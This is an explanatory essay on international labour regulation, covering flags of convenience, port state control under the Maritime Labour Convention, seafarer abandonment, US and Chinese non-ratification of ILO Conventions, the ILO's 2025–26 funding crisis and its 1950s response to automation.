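Every ship has to sail under one country's flag, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the country, but often there is none. An owner can register a ship in a foreign country just for its lower taxes or lighter rules, a practice unions call using a flag of convenience. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a worldwide body of unions, has campaigned against these flags since 1948 and estimates that about 30% of the world's 100,000 merchant ships fly them. The ITF's *Seafarer abandonment crisis* (2026) traces the practice to the 1920s, when an American line used Panama's flag to get round Prohibition.

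The country that runs the register earns fees from it, so it has a reason to attract ships and little reason to be strict with their owners. *Abandoned at Sea and Stranded in Port*, by Simic, Hess and colleagues, describes strong competition between flag states and reports that Panama has the largest fleet, with 8,662 ships. If Panama alone raised its standards, owners could move to another register without changing a ship's route or cargo. The ITF mentions one tanker, the Marinera, that has had six names since 2020 and sailed under five flags.

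### Certificates and port state control

Vacotto (2026), who heads the ILO's maritime unit, writes in *Twenty years of the MLC, 2006* that the organisation had more than 65 separate instruments on work at sea by 2006. States had ratified different ones, so two ships in the same harbour could be under quite different rules. The Maritime Labour Convention combined the standards in one text covering pay, hours of rest, cabins, food, medical care and the journey home.

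The flag state is still responsible for its ships, and must inspect them and issue a maritime labour certificate, which lasts up to five years. The ship also carries a declaration setting out how its owner meets the rules. Ships that make international voyages need both documents if their gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume, is at least 500. Many flag states leave the inspections to private companies. In ETF's *20 years of the maritime labour convention MLC 2006* (2026), European transport unions accepted that the declaration usually serves as first evidence of compliance but insisted that it cannot replace a rigorous inspection.

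A flag state that depends on registration fees may not inspect its ships strictly, so the Convention adds port state control, which lets the country whose port a ship enters inspect it and, if necessary, stop it from leaving. An inspector normally begins with the certificate and declaration. A closer inspection follows if these papers are missing or invalid, if there are clear signs of poor conditions, if someone complains, or if there is reasonable suspicion that the owner changed the ship's flag to avoid the Convention.

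Under the Maritime Labour Convention, a port state that has ratified must ensure that ships from non-ratifying states "do not receive more favorable treatment" than others (quoted in Shiferaw, 2021). Ships from states that stay out of the treaty therefore still have to meet its standards in those ports.

### Thirty states and a third of the fleet

To come into force, the Convention needed 30 ratifications instead of the usual two, from states that together had at least 33% of the world's gross tonnage. Neither many states with small fleets nor a few with large registers could bring it into force on their own. States that ratified early therefore knew the rules would not bind them until a large part of the world's fleet was under the same obligations.

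The threshold served some of the same purpose as the conditional ratifications of the 1920s, but it was much harder to block. France had made its ratification conditional on those of Germany and Britain, so either country could keep it out. Any 30 states could bring the Maritime Labour Convention into force, as long as they had enough ships. The Philippines and Russia both ratified on 20 August 2012, the day the Convention reached its threshold. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Why are some countries listed on the ILO MLC 2006 website* explains that it took effect a year later.

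*When does the MLC apply*, by Seafarers' Rights International, lists Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and the Bahamas among the first 30 states to ratify the convention. This group includes large flags of convenience. The Marshall Islands ratified in 2007 and Panama in 2009, while Japan did not ratify until August 2013.

The Convention is also easier to change than older ones. Governments normally have to ratify a revised ILO treaty again, which can leave some under the old rules and others under the new. The Maritime Labour Convention puts its detailed standards in a code with its own amendment procedure. A committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers adopts an amendment, and the ILO Conference then votes on it. If the Conference approves, the amendment takes effect unless more than 40% of the ratifying states, representing at least 40% of the ratifying states' total tonnage,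 object within a set period, normally two years. A single state can still opt out by giving notice.

The Conference approved one set of amendments in June 2016, which took effect for 79 states on 8 January 2019, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments of 2016 to the Maritime Labour Convention, 2006*. An earlier set, in force since January 2017 according to i-law's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006, as amended*, requires shipowners to have insurance or similar cover for crews they abandon.

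### One ship from arrival to release

An imaginary cargo ship with a crew of twelve sails under the flag of Vanuatu. A table in Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* shows that Vanuatu had not ratified the Convention by the end of 2025. The ship arrives in Rotterdam. The Netherlands belongs to the Paris MoU, an agreement under which Canada and 26 European countries inspect foreign ships and share the results. Riskier ships are inspected first, and Vanuatu is on the Paris MoU's black list because 48 of 339 inspections of Vanuatu's ships between 2023 and 2025 ended in detention.

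If a ship is registered in Panama, which has ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, and its papers are in order, the port inspector may end the labour inspection after seeing its maritime labour certificate. A ship from a state that has not ratified the Convention has no certificate the inspector can accept, and Paris MoU's *Guidelines on ILO MLC 2006* (2026) require a more detailed inspection. The inspector reads the employment agreements and wage accounts, compares the rest records with the ship's log, checks the cabins and food store, and talks to the crew in private.

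She finds that the owner has not paid the crew of 12 for two months. At $1,500 a month each, he owes them $36,000. The food store is also almost empty. She records each fault as a deficiency. EduMaritime's *MLC 2006 Regulation 5.2 Port State Responsibilities* explains that she could set a deadline for fixing a minor deficiency and let the ship sail. If the breach is serious or repeated, or the crew is in danger, she can detain the ship until the owner puts things right. The owner sends the wages and buys food. The inspector returns to check and releases the ship on the fifth day.

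If the ship earns $8,000 a day, the delay has cost $40,000, more than the owner had withheld. He gained nothing from Vanuatu's absence from the treaty, because his ship had to meet the same standards as a Panamanian one and, without a valid certificate, could not avoid the longer inspection. The ban on importing white phosphorus matches affected foreign factories in a similar way. Both methods require a place where officials can physically stop a ship or its goods, and AI services may not have an equivalent.

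Breaking the rules can still save an owner money, whatever flag his ship flies. Paying on time costs him $36,000. If he pays only when an inspector catches him, he spends $76,000 if caught and nothing otherwise. On these figures, cheating costs him more on average only if his chance of being caught is above 47% (36/76).

Australia adds to the penalty for breaches by banning ships from its waters. In 2026 the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) inspected a ship in Newcastle after its crew complained that they had not been paid for two months. Shipping Telegraph's *AMSA stops bulker for unpaid wages and deficiencies* reports that eight of the crew were owed $46,334 and that inspectors found 18 deficiencies, four of them grounds for detention. Once the owner had corrected these, AMSA banned the ship until September. According to gCaptain (2026), AMSA banned another ship, the BBG Wuzhou,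 for six months after finding almost seven months of unpaid wages, even though it flew the flag of Liberia, which has ratified the convention.

Ports differ widely in how often they detain ships. Under the Tokyo MOU, a similar agreement among 22 authorities around the Pacific, Singapore detained 45 ships in 528 inspections in 2025, while Vietnam detained 3 in 3,076 and Malaysia 3 in 1,184. Singapore inspected only 3% of the ships that called, nearly all of them high-risk, which accounts for part of the gap. But Vietnam also inspected more than 1,300 high-risk ships. An owner with violations to hide can look for cargoes on routes where detention is rare.

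### Why shipowners supported it

A rival registered in any country can undercut a shipowner who pays his crew properly, but port inspectors can check that rival's ships whatever flag they fly. When the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, marked the treaty's twentieth anniversary with the ILO, it credited the Convention with reducing unfair competition based on poor labour conditions (IMO, 2026). Unlike the lead producers of the 1920s, responsible shipowners therefore gain when more states join.

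Schuler (2026) reports in *Twenty Years of Seafarer Protections* that the International Chamber of Shipping, whose member associations represent over 80% of the merchant fleet, joined the ILO and the ITF in calling for full implementation of the convention. Because this call came twenty years after the vote, it is better evidence that shipowners are satisfied with the convention now than of why they accepted it in 2006. They probably also preferred one set of rules to dozens.

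Large registers had a commercial reason to ratify. A valid certificate gets a ship through port faster, and a register that couldn't offer one would have been less attractive to owners with regular business in Europe or Japan. This may be why some flags of convenience joined before several traditional shipping nations.

### What inspectors have found

In 2022 Oman became the hundredth state to ratify the Convention, which by then covered more than 96% of world tonnage, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Maritime Labour Convention reaches 100th ratification* (2022). Vacotto gives 112 ratifications in 2026 and still puts the share at over 96%. The newer parties listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Maritime Labour Convention, 2006* include Comoros, Egypt, Pakistan, Ecuador and, in January 2026, the Solomon Islands.

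The two largest sets of inspection results come from the Tokyo MOU's report and Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| 2025 | Paris MoU | Tokyo MOU |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 16,474 | 35,546 |
| Detentions | 688 (4.18%) | 1,255 (3.53%) |
| Deficiencies of all kinds | 51,797 | 90,168 |
| Labour deficiencies | 10,734 (21%) | 9,108 (10%) |

The detentions cover every kind of fault, and fire safety is the most common problem in both regions. The labour shares are not strictly comparable, because the two agreements classify deficiencies differently and several Tokyo members have not ratified the Convention.

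In the Paris region, most labour deficiencies concerned health and safety, medical care, cabins or food. Contracts, pay and hours made up only 2.4% of all deficiencies. In late 2024 the Paris members ran a three-month campaign on wages and contracts and detained 30 of 3,863 ships on those grounds, or 0.78%. The Paris MoU took this as a good level of compliance, which may be right, but the low rate could also reflect how hard pay violations are to detect. An inspector can see a broken toilet at once, while uncovering false pay records takes time and a willing witness. In 2023 Australia's regulator, AMSA, found forged signatures on contracts after the ITF passed on a complaint. It held the ship until the owner had paid about A$76,890 in wages, and warned Japan, where the ship was going next.

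These figures cannot show whether life on board has improved since 2013. The Tokyo detention rate was 3.67% in 2015, 3.13% in 2019 and 3.53% in 2025, and the Paris rate is higher than before the pandemic. Both agreements target riskier ships for inspection, and a rise in labour deficiencies could reflect worse conditions on ships or more attentive inspectors. IMO credits the Convention with concrete improvements for millions of seafarers but cites no measurements. A good test would compare the same kinds of ships, under the same flags, before and after ratification.

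### Abandoned crews

Under the Convention, an owner has abandoned a seafarer if it fails to pay for the journey home, leaves the seafarer without necessary support, or otherwise cuts ties, which includes not paying wages for at least two months. The ITF counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, both about a third more than the year before. Their employers owed them $25.8 million, of which the ITF had recovered $16.5 million. Abandoned seafarers are a small share of a workforce of nearly two million, but they can be stuck on board for months without pay or enough to eat.

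Of the 410 abandoned ships, 337 (82%) flew flags of convenience, although only about 30% of the fleet does. That is roughly 11 abandonments per 1,000 ships, against 1 per 1,000 under other flags. The flag itself may not explain the whole difference. Some of these registers accept very old ships that others would refuse, and ITF inspectors concentrate on flags of convenience, so they are more likely to hear of cases there.

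Five states supplied half of the abandoned ships, and all five have ratified the Convention.

| Flag | Ships abandoned in 2025 (ITF) | Detention rate in 2025 (Paris MoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 68 | 5.4% |
| Tanzania | 41 | 28.2% |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | 40 | 14.0% |
| Comoros | 34 | 23.6% |
| Palau | 21 | 14.4% |

Panama's total partly reflects its size. Liberia, another very large flag of convenience, had 17 abandoned ships, and the Marshall Islands had a detention rate of 3.3%, below the Paris average. The small registers do much worse for their size. Simic and colleagues report that some of them remove a ship from the register once its owner has abandoned it, and so escape their duty to bring the crew home.

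The insurance rule of 2017 has not closed this gap. The ITF could not identify an insurer for 192 of the 410 ships, and having an insurer does not guarantee that the crew will get help. Four Indian seafarers on the Eleen Armonia, off Nigeria, had gone without pay since June 2025. In December the insurer offered to help them leave, then told them it was waiting for the company's permission.

Ports are another weak point. The 96% figure counts ships by flag, so it can include ships that spend most of their time in ports where nobody has to apply the Convention. Türkiye, with 61 ships, and the United Arab Emirates, with 54, had the most abandonments in 2025, and neither country had ratified the Convention by the end of 2024.

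### Worse conduct or better reporting

The number of abandoned ships rose from 20 in 2016 to 132 in 2023, 312 in 2024 and 410 in 2025. Some of this increase is due to better reporting. The ITF filed 94% of the cases that Simic and colleagues studied from 2019 to 2024, and 98% of those in 2025, so the count depends heavily on what one organisation can find. Its inspectors could not board ships freely again until pandemic restrictions ended in 2023. Flag states reported 29 of the 854 cases in the study, and port states reported none.

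Access is a less convincing explanation for the 31% rise between 2024 and 2025, because the restrictions had ended well before then. The Emirates also had more cases than any other country in the study even though the ITF has no inspectors there, so the location of ITF inspectors doesn't fully explain the pattern. In the Paris region, serious labour deficiencies and abandonments rose together. This also suggests worse conduct, although closer attention could have raised both counts. Nobody has worked out how much of the increase each cause explains.

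Ships that carry oil in breach of sanctions, often called shadow fleets, may be adding to the problem. Aivaliotis's article is titled *Record 6,000 sailors abandoned in 2025, mostly by shadow fleets*, but the ITF's figures do not support "mostly". The ITF gives no count of shadow-fleet ships, and the type most often abandoned was the general cargo ship, not the oil tanker, accounting for 164 of the 410 ships.

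These fleets show how owners can avoid port state control altogether. Paris MoU (2025) acknowledges that its inspections cannot deal effectively with ships that never call at ports in its region. Many such ships have hidden owners or false papers. The number of abandoned ships whose flag the ITF could not establish rose from 20 in 2024 to 46 in 2025. Also in 2025, Tokyo MOU inspectors boarded ships flying the flag of Sint Maarten 32 times. Sint Maarten has no international register, so the crews of such ships have no flag state to turn to.

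More seafarers from India were abandoned in 2025 than from any other country. In September of that year, India's shipping authority told recruitment agencies to stop sending Indians to 86 ships linked to repeated abandonments, and threatened to take away the licences of agencies that disobeyed. This can affect ships that avoid ports with strict inspections, but their owners may still be able to hire from countries without such a list.

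## Non-ratification by the United States and China

The United States has never ratified the Maritime Labour Convention, which came into force without it. It has ratified only 14 ILO Conventions, and China has still not ratified the two main ones on trade unions. The two countries have the world's largest economies and lead in AI. By the reasoning of the ILO's founders, countries that compete with them should hesitate to bind themselves. Few seem to have hesitated, and unpaid American dues have recently hurt the ILO much more than the lack of American ratifications.

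### The two records

The average ILO member has ratified over forty Conventions. The United States has ratified 14, of which ten are in force, according to Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, in RealClearWorld's *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO*. China had ratified 28 by August 2022, according to the ILO (2022).

The ILO calls some Conventions "fundamental". Until June 2022 there were eight, on union rights, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. The table shows how many of the eight some large economies had ratified by the end of that year.

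| Country | Ratified | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Germany | 8 | None |
| Brazil | 7 | Freedom of association (No. 87) |
| Japan | 7 | Discrimination (No. 111) |
| China | 6 | Freedom of association (No. 87), collective bargaining (No. 98) |
| India | 6 | The same two as China |
| United States | 2 | All except No. 105 on forced labour and No. 182 on child labour |

The Conference then added two Conventions on health and safety, bringing the number of fundamental Conventions to ten. The United States has ratified neither of the two and China has ratified one, so their totals are two and seven. ILO (2021) had counted only four for China. Two of the other three are new ratifications, and the third is the health and safety Convention, which China ratified in 2007, long before the ILO classed it as fundamental.

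### American membership

The ILO held its first Conference in Washington, but the United States was not a member. On 19 November 1919 the Senate voted down the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the ILO's constitution. Nine days later the delegates adopted the Hours Convention. The United States did not join the ILO until 1934, under Franklin Roosevelt, after Congress passed a resolution that let it join without joining the League of Nations.

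In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, gave two years' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ILO. He complained that communist governments controlled their countries' worker and employer delegates, and that the ILO condemned some states without an inquiry while ignoring abuses in others. American unions were also angry that the Conference had admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer that June. The United States, which had paid a quarter of the ILO's budget, left in November 1977. It rejoined in February 1980, when President Carter judged that the ILO had become less political and had begun to look into abuses in the Soviet Union.

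The United States left the ILO over how the organisation behaved, and the cost of its standards had little to do with the decision. Leaving freed American employers from few obligations, because the country had by then ratified only seven Conventions, nearly all of them about seafarers.

### Why the United States ratifies so little

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and the treaty can then override state law. Harry Truman sent Convention No. 87 to the Senate in 1949, and the Senate has never voted on it.

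Federalism was once a stronger reason for the United States not to ratify than it is now. When the Supreme Court struck down federal child labour laws, the federal government could hardly promise other countries a minimum working age. Since the late 1930s the Court has let Congress regulate wages, hours and child labour nationally. The ILO's constitution also allows federal countries to refer a Convention to their states or provinces if the subject falls within their powers. But US states still run their own prisons and set the rules for their own employees, and many senators do not want a treaty to change those rules.

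American governments therefore ratify, as a practice, only Conventions that existing law meets. A panel of officials, employers and unions compares each Convention with federal and state law. It found conflicts between US law and five of the original eight fundamental Conventions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Labor Organization (ILO)*. For example, Convention No. 29 on forced labour restricts the hiring out of prisoners to private companies, which some states allow. The main federal law on unions excludes farm workers and supervisors, and North Carolina bans collective bargaining by public employees. Federal law also lets 12-year-olds work on farms outside school hours if a parent agrees.

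The other three Conventions do not conflict with US law, and the United States has ratified two of them. The Senate took about three months to approve No. 182, on the worst forms of child labour, in 1999. President Clinton sent the Senate the third, on discrimination, in 1998, but it still has not voted on it. Conflicts with existing law therefore cannot fully explain why the United States has not ratified more Conventions. Senators have little reason to spend time on a treaty that changes nothing at home, unless nobody wants to be seen opposing it.

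Employers have also resisted ratification. The United States Council for International Business, which represents them at the ILO, explained in *U.S. Ratification of ILO Core Labor Standards* (2007) why the country had not ratified the other five. It stressed that the United States need only obey the letter of Conventions it has ratified. Employers have generally worried that ratification would reopen labour law they had fought over in Congress. The Heritage Foundation (2021), a conservative think tank, saw the rarity of ratification as a sign that ILO membership does little for American interests at home, but it valued the ILO for improving conditions abroad.

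None of these reasons depends on what competitors do. The Senate is not waiting for China to ratify Convention No. 87, so a conditional ratification like France's in 1927 would not solve the problem.

### China, unions and forced labour

Chinese law allows only one trade union organisation, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads. Convention No. 87 gives workers the right to set up organisations of their own choice without asking permission, so China would have to end the federation's monopoly to comply. The government kept the monopoly when it joined the UN covenant on economic and social rights in 2001, declaring that it would apply the article on forming unions in line with its own constitution and laws.

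China's main motive for banning independent unions is probably political. A party that allows no rivals has good reason to fear an independent mass organisation, and Chinese leaders saw Solidarity help end communist rule in Poland. The ban also benefits Chinese exporters, since independent unions might push up wages. But if the main motive is political, China would keep the ban even if every competitor ratified.

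China had more freedom to act on forced labour. Its legislature approved Conventions No. 29 and No. 105 in April 2022, and the government deposited the ratifications that August. The state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported the labour ministry's statement that China had always opposed forced labour and that ratification showed its firm position.

The timing suggests that outside pressure also mattered. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China ratifies two ILO conventions on forced labour* (2022) noted that the UN's human rights chief was about to visit. In an investment agreement negotiated with the European Union in 2020, China had promised to work towards ratifying both conventions. The European Parliament stopped work on that agreement in 2021, but China may have hoped to revive it. The US Congress had also barred imports from Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, unless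 the importer could show that they were made without forced labour.

Having ratified the Conventions, China must now report to the ILO on forced labour, and other states bound by the same Convention can file complaints against it. The United States could therefore complain under No. 105, which prohibits forced labour for certain purposes, including political punishment, economic development and racial discrimination. It has not ratified No. 29, so it could not complain under that Convention's broader definition, which covers almost any work that people do unwillingly under threat of a penalty.

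In a 2026 report quoted by RealClearWorld, the ILO called on China to "immediately cease any discriminatory practices" against Uyghurs and other minorities. It noted evidence of coercive labour transfer programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet, and said that people who refuse generally risk detention. Schaefer finds this more forceful than what China usually hears from the UN, and attributes the difference to the ILO giving votes to employers and workers, who care less than governments about diplomatic courtesy. But the ILO's experts had already raised Xinjiang under the Convention on discrimination, which China ratified in 2006. The two new ratifications gave the experts more grounds for criticism, and the 2026 report suggests that ratification has not ended the abuses.

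### Standards for trade partners

The United States regularly asks other countries to respect labour standards that it has not ratified itself, as in its trade agreements with Cambodia in October 2025 and Jordan in July 2026.

The Congressional Research Service found that the United States had put the ILO's principles into trade agreements but had never included a Convention. By 2022 every ILO member had accepted the principles by virtue of membership, whereas a Convention adds detailed duties and review by ILO experts. The United States can therefore demand that Cambodia respect union rights without defending its own exclusion of farm workers. Schaefer adds that this approach has a practical advantage, because governments that would refuse to adopt American standards are more willing to accept "international" ones.

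The 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada has the strongest enforcement. Workers' organisations can petition the American government about a particular Mexican factory, and the government can put tariffs on that factory's goods alone. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, credits the procedure with rehiring or back pay for more than 36,000 Mexican workers. The procedure is far from symmetrical, since Mexico can bring a case about an American workplace only if the employer is already under an enforced order from the US labour board.

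In March 2026 the Trump administration opened investigations into countries that fail to ban imports made with forced labour, which could lead to tariffs on their goods. FLWG (2026), a coalition of retailers' and importers' associations, submitted comments on the investigations. The United States has had such a ban since 1930 and was asking other countries to adopt one too, but it has still not ratified Convention No. 29, the main Convention on forced labour.

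Trade partners can fairly call it hypocritical for the United States to demand labour standards from them under conventions it has not ratified, but many accept the terms because they need American customers. Cambodia's garment factories improved working conditions after 1999 in return for a larger share of the American market, and Cambodia did not require the Senate to ratify more ILO conventions first.

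### The funding crisis of 2025 and 2026

The ILO's budget for 2026 and 2027 is $930 million, of which the United States is supposed to pay 22%. In August 2025 the White House announced a "pocket rescission" of $5 billion in foreign aid and payments to international organisations (*Historic Pocket Rescission Package Eliminates Woke, Weaponized, and Wasteful Spending*, 2025). In a pocket rescission, the White House asks Congress to cancel money so late in the budget year that the money expires before Congress acts. Reuters reported that $107 million of the $5 billion was for the ILO, which the White House accused of trying to "punish U.S. corporate interests abroad".

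That October, Gilbert Houngbo, the head of the ILO, warned staff that he might have to cut up to 295 posts, about 8% of the workforce (Reuters, 2025). In November he told the Governing Body to expect a shortfall of up to 20% (The Jakarta Post, 2025), and it gave him permission to draw up structural reforms.

The United States still wanted influence at the ILO. The organization's largest contributor usually fills the post of deputy director-general. The administration first put forward Nels Nordquist, a White House economic adviser, who later withdrew. In April 2026 the ILO appointed the administration's second candidate, Sheng Li, even though the United States owed 173 million Swiss francs for 2024 and 2025 and another 84 million for 2026, according to AFP (2026). The State Department had told Congress it meant to pay $50 million, but the ILO did not receive the money and cancelled the appointment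 on 1 June.

Le Poidevin and Farge (2026) reported in *UN labour agency freezes US official's appointment over unpaid dues* that the United States owed the ILO 257 million francs ($328 million) at the end of May. The ILO had frozen hiring and non-essential travel, and a staff member told them that 120 posts could be cut by January. Diplomats called the demand for payment an ultimatum, but the ILO denied that it was one. Schaefer blames the US administration for seeking the appointment without saying publicly that the country would remain a member.

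Other governments were also behind on their payments to the ILO. The global union federation IndustriALL named China and Germany among them in *ILO Financial Crisis Workers Rights Under Threat* (2026). By 17 July, members owed 368 million francs, according to the Thai news site Prachatai (2026). The United States owed 70% of that. The ILO planned to save $116.3 million by its 2028–29 budget, an eighth of its current two-year budget.

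Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration’s Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers* (2026) estimates that the United States still owed the ILO roughly $300 million in late September. If it pays nothing by January 2027, it will be three years behind. Members lose their vote when they are two years behind, unless the Conference makes an exception.

The crisis was also an issue in the election of the next director-general. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, stood against Houngbo and called for a change of course. On 30 October the leaders of the international employers' and union organisations agreed to back Houngbo, which annoyed some unions that opposed his cuts (Sassmannshausen, *Internationale Arbeitsorganisation*, 2026). Those two groups have half of the Governing Body's 56 votes. Houngbo won on 16 November with 51 votes and five abstentions (Wang, *国际劳工组织总干事洪博获连任*, 2026).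 He has promised more reforms to put the ILO's finances in order (Xinhua, *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General*, 2026).

### Why American importers want the ILO funded

On 2 September 2026, ten American organisations asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to restore US funding for the ILO immediately. The signatories of their letter, *U.S. Business Community Urges Trump Administration Immediately Restoring/Continuing Funding* (2026), included the US Chamber of Commerce, two retail federations, and groups representing the seafood, clothing and footwear industries. They argued that the ILO protects American companies from competitors who gain an unfair advantage by treating workers badly. The ILO's founders made the same argument in 1919, but the White House had said nearly the opposite a year before the letter.

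The American Apparel & Footwear Association (AAFA, 2025) says that 97% of the clothes, shoes and accessories sold in the United States come from abroad. Importers want foreign workers to have better conditions, even though this could make goods more expensive, because a shop that pays for decent conditions in its suppliers' factories has to compete with shops that do not. Suppose the first shop buys a shirt for $5.20 while its rival pays $5 to a factory that cheats on overtime. If inspectors hold both factories to the same law, the rival loses its 20-cent advantage.

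Importers also face a legal risk. If a retailer orders 50,000 pairs of shoes at $20 each, customs officers who suspect forced labour can hold $1 million of stock while the selling season passes. The retailer may know its own supplier well but not know who picked the cotton for the lining. The ILO has staff in dozens of countries and runs Better Work, a programme that checks garment factories and publishes the results. For most companies, drawing on this work costs less than gathering the same information alone.

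The groups wrote the letter to lobby, and they flattered their reader by describing the ILO's core standards as ones "the U.S. created and upholds in its own laws", although the government's own panel found that five of the original eight fundamental Conventions conflict with American law. They also warned that American employers would lose their votes at the Conference if the country withdrew. They said nothing about ratification. They wanted the ILO to raise standards in the countries they buy from, which requires no change in American law.

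### Whether other countries stayed out too

American and Chinese abstention does not appear to have undone the Conventions. If it had, countries that compete with Chinese factories should have been the first to hold back, but several have ratified. Mexico ratified No. 98 on collective bargaining in 2018, Vietnam followed in 2019, and South Korea ratified both union Conventions in 2021. All three export many of the same goods as China. No. 87 now has 157 ratifications without either of the two largest economies.

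Market access probably mattered more. Mexico was negotiating its new trade agreement with the United States, and Vietnam and South Korea had promised in trade agreements with the European Union to work towards ratification. The EU took South Korea to a panel of experts over its slow progress towards ratification.

Like China, India has not ratified the union Conventions, and the reason it gives is that it restricts the union rights of government employees. India ratified the Convention on discrimination in 1960 (VVGNLI, *Ratification for India*), 46 years before China, and the United States has still not ratified it.

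States have seldom left a fundamental Convention. Singapore withdrew from No. 105 in 1979 and Malaysia in 1990, but both were in dispute with the ILO's experts over their own laws. When the United States left the ILO in 1977, no other major power followed. The Conference kept adopting Conventions, including a 1978 Convention on labour administration that the United States ratified in 1995.

Ratifications are an imperfect test, because a government can ratify and then let its factories compete by breaking the rules. Vietnam still has no independent union federation. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race to the bottom in practice either, but their method relies on changes from one year to the next. Because China repressed independent unions throughout the period, the study cannot show how other countries would have treated such unions if China had allowed them.

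Abstention did more harm where governments had made their own consent conditional on other countries joining, as Britain did with the match treaty and the Netherlands did with the Hours Convention. Those treaties raised costs directly, which rules on union rights often don't. The many ratifications of Convention No. 87, on union rights, are therefore weak evidence that a costly standard could work without the United States and China.

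The Maritime Labour Convention imposes costs, and American ships are subject to its inspections in foreign ports even though the United States has not ratified it. The US Coast Guard offers these ships certificates of voluntary compliance, which can help them avoid longer inspections.

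## The ILO's response to automation in the 1950s and 1960s

The ILO has never adopted a Convention to limit how many workers an employer may replace with machines. Its founders' reasoning could have supported one, because a firm or country that keeps its workers can lose orders to one that mechanises. In the 1930s the ILO proposed shorter hours for everyone, and in the 1960s it asked governments to pursue full employment and employers to reduce the harm dismissals did to workers. Dockers got the clearest bargain, under which ports could bring in containers and registered dockers would have priority for the remaining work and some security of employment or income.

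### The forty-hour week as a share of progress

The ILO adopted Convention No. 47, the *Forty-Hour Week Convention, 1935*, in response to the Depression. Its preamble gives two reasons for shortening the working week: millions of people were out of work through no fault of their own, and workers ought to "share in the benefits of the rapid technical progress" of modern industry.

Competition makes it hard for one country to grant such a share. In the cloth example, suppose A and B both buy looms that let a weaver make 20% more cloth an hour. B keeps a 48-hour week, so its wage cost per bolt falls from $6 to $5 and, leaving aside the price of the looms, its cloth costs $9 a bolt. A cuts the week to 40 hours and keeps weekly pay the same. Its weavers make as much cloth in a week as before, so a bolt still costs $10 and B undercuts it.

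If A had refused the looms, its cloth would also have cost $10, and its weavers would still be working 48 hours a week. An agreement between the two countries could protect either policy from competition. An agreement to shorten hours would give weavers in both countries eight more free hours a week, whereas an agreement to refuse the looms would benefit only the weavers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

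In 1936 France introduced a forty-hour week on its own, without cutting pay. Prices rose, the government devalued the franc that autumn, and later governments had relaxed the law by the end of 1938. Large wage rises took effect at the same time as the shorter week, so it was only one of the causes.

A state that ratified Convention No. 47 approved the principle of a forty-hour week, provided that living standards did not fall, and promised to apply it only in industries for which it accepted further Conventions. This was a much weaker commitment than a forty-hour law, but by 1948 only New Zealand had ratified the Convention. Two narrower Conventions, which limited shift workers in automated glassworks to an average of 42 hours a week, had seven and six ratifications. A forty-hour Convention for textiles, where export competition was probably much stronger, never came into force.

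The Soviet Union became the second state to ratify Convention No. 47 in June 1956, two years after it rejoined the ILO. By 2023 fifteen states had ratified it, nine of them former Soviet republics. Some of the others had shortened their working week before ratifying. New Zealand passed its forty-hour law in 1936 and ratified in 1938, and South Korea ratified in 2011, a few months after extending its forty-hour law to small firms. The eight-hour day had also been adopted by more countries than had ratified Convention No. 1, but that Convention, unlike No. 47, set a binding limit.

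### David Morse's report of 1957

David Morse, an American lawyer, was Director-General of the ILO from 1948 to 1970. In 1956 he told the Conference that the organisation should make people more aware of what new industrial processes, such as automation and atomic energy, meant for social policy. A year later he made automation the main subject of his annual report. The ILO's 105-page *Report of the Director-General. Part I, Automation and other technological developments* (1957) was the first item on the agenda when the Conference opened on 5 June. Delegates, advisers and observers came from 73 member countries and ten territories, according to the journal summary *International Labor Organization* (1957). Convention No. 47 came into force during the session, 22 years after its adoption.

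The ILO expected automation to affect almost all of its work. Its *Seventh Report submitted to the Council of Europe* (1957) listed employment, wages, hours, training, social security and relations between managers and unions. In all these areas, governments and employers can adapt to machines after they are installed. When the ILO's committee for the metal trades discussed automation that May, it spent much of the time on how managers and unions could work together better.

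The Conference passed resolutions that June on subjects from safety in mines to the testing of nuclear weapons, but the ILO's list includes none on automation. One resolution, on hours of work, led to a full debate the next year and, according to the ILO's *Eighth Report transmitted to the Council of Europe* (1958), to a request for a new instrument. The Conference adopted that instrument in 1962, but only as a Recommendation. It made the forty-hour week a goal for governments to reach in stages, and said they should consider productivity gains from automation, among other things, in setting the pace. In 1958, after a recession in North America, the Conference also adopted a resolution on promoting employment.

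### What the ILO's members wanted from machines

Unions mostly bargained over the terms on which employers introduced machines. In 1955 the American car workers' union, under Walter Reuther, got Ford to set up a fund that topped up the state benefits of workers it laid off. American miners had gone further in 1950, when their union accepted mechanisation in return for higher pay and contributions to a welfare fund. *The International Labour Organization* (Maul 2019) describes how unions at the ILO distrusted Morse's enthusiasm for "productivity", which they associated with American ideas of progress. They worried that owners would keep the proceeds.

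Employers wanted to install machines and saw little need for international rules about the consequences. Their attitude to new ILO standards was clear at a meeting on civil aviation in late 1956. The workers' side proposed conclusions on flight crews' hours and on their income after they could no longer fly, but the employers' side saw no need for further ILO action in the industry.

Communists argued that capitalism was the reason automation caused unemployment, and they were proud of how quickly the Soviet Union was automating. As long as the West remained capitalist, they supported higher wages and better unemployment insurance there. Limiting machines would have made no sense on this view, because their owners were at fault.

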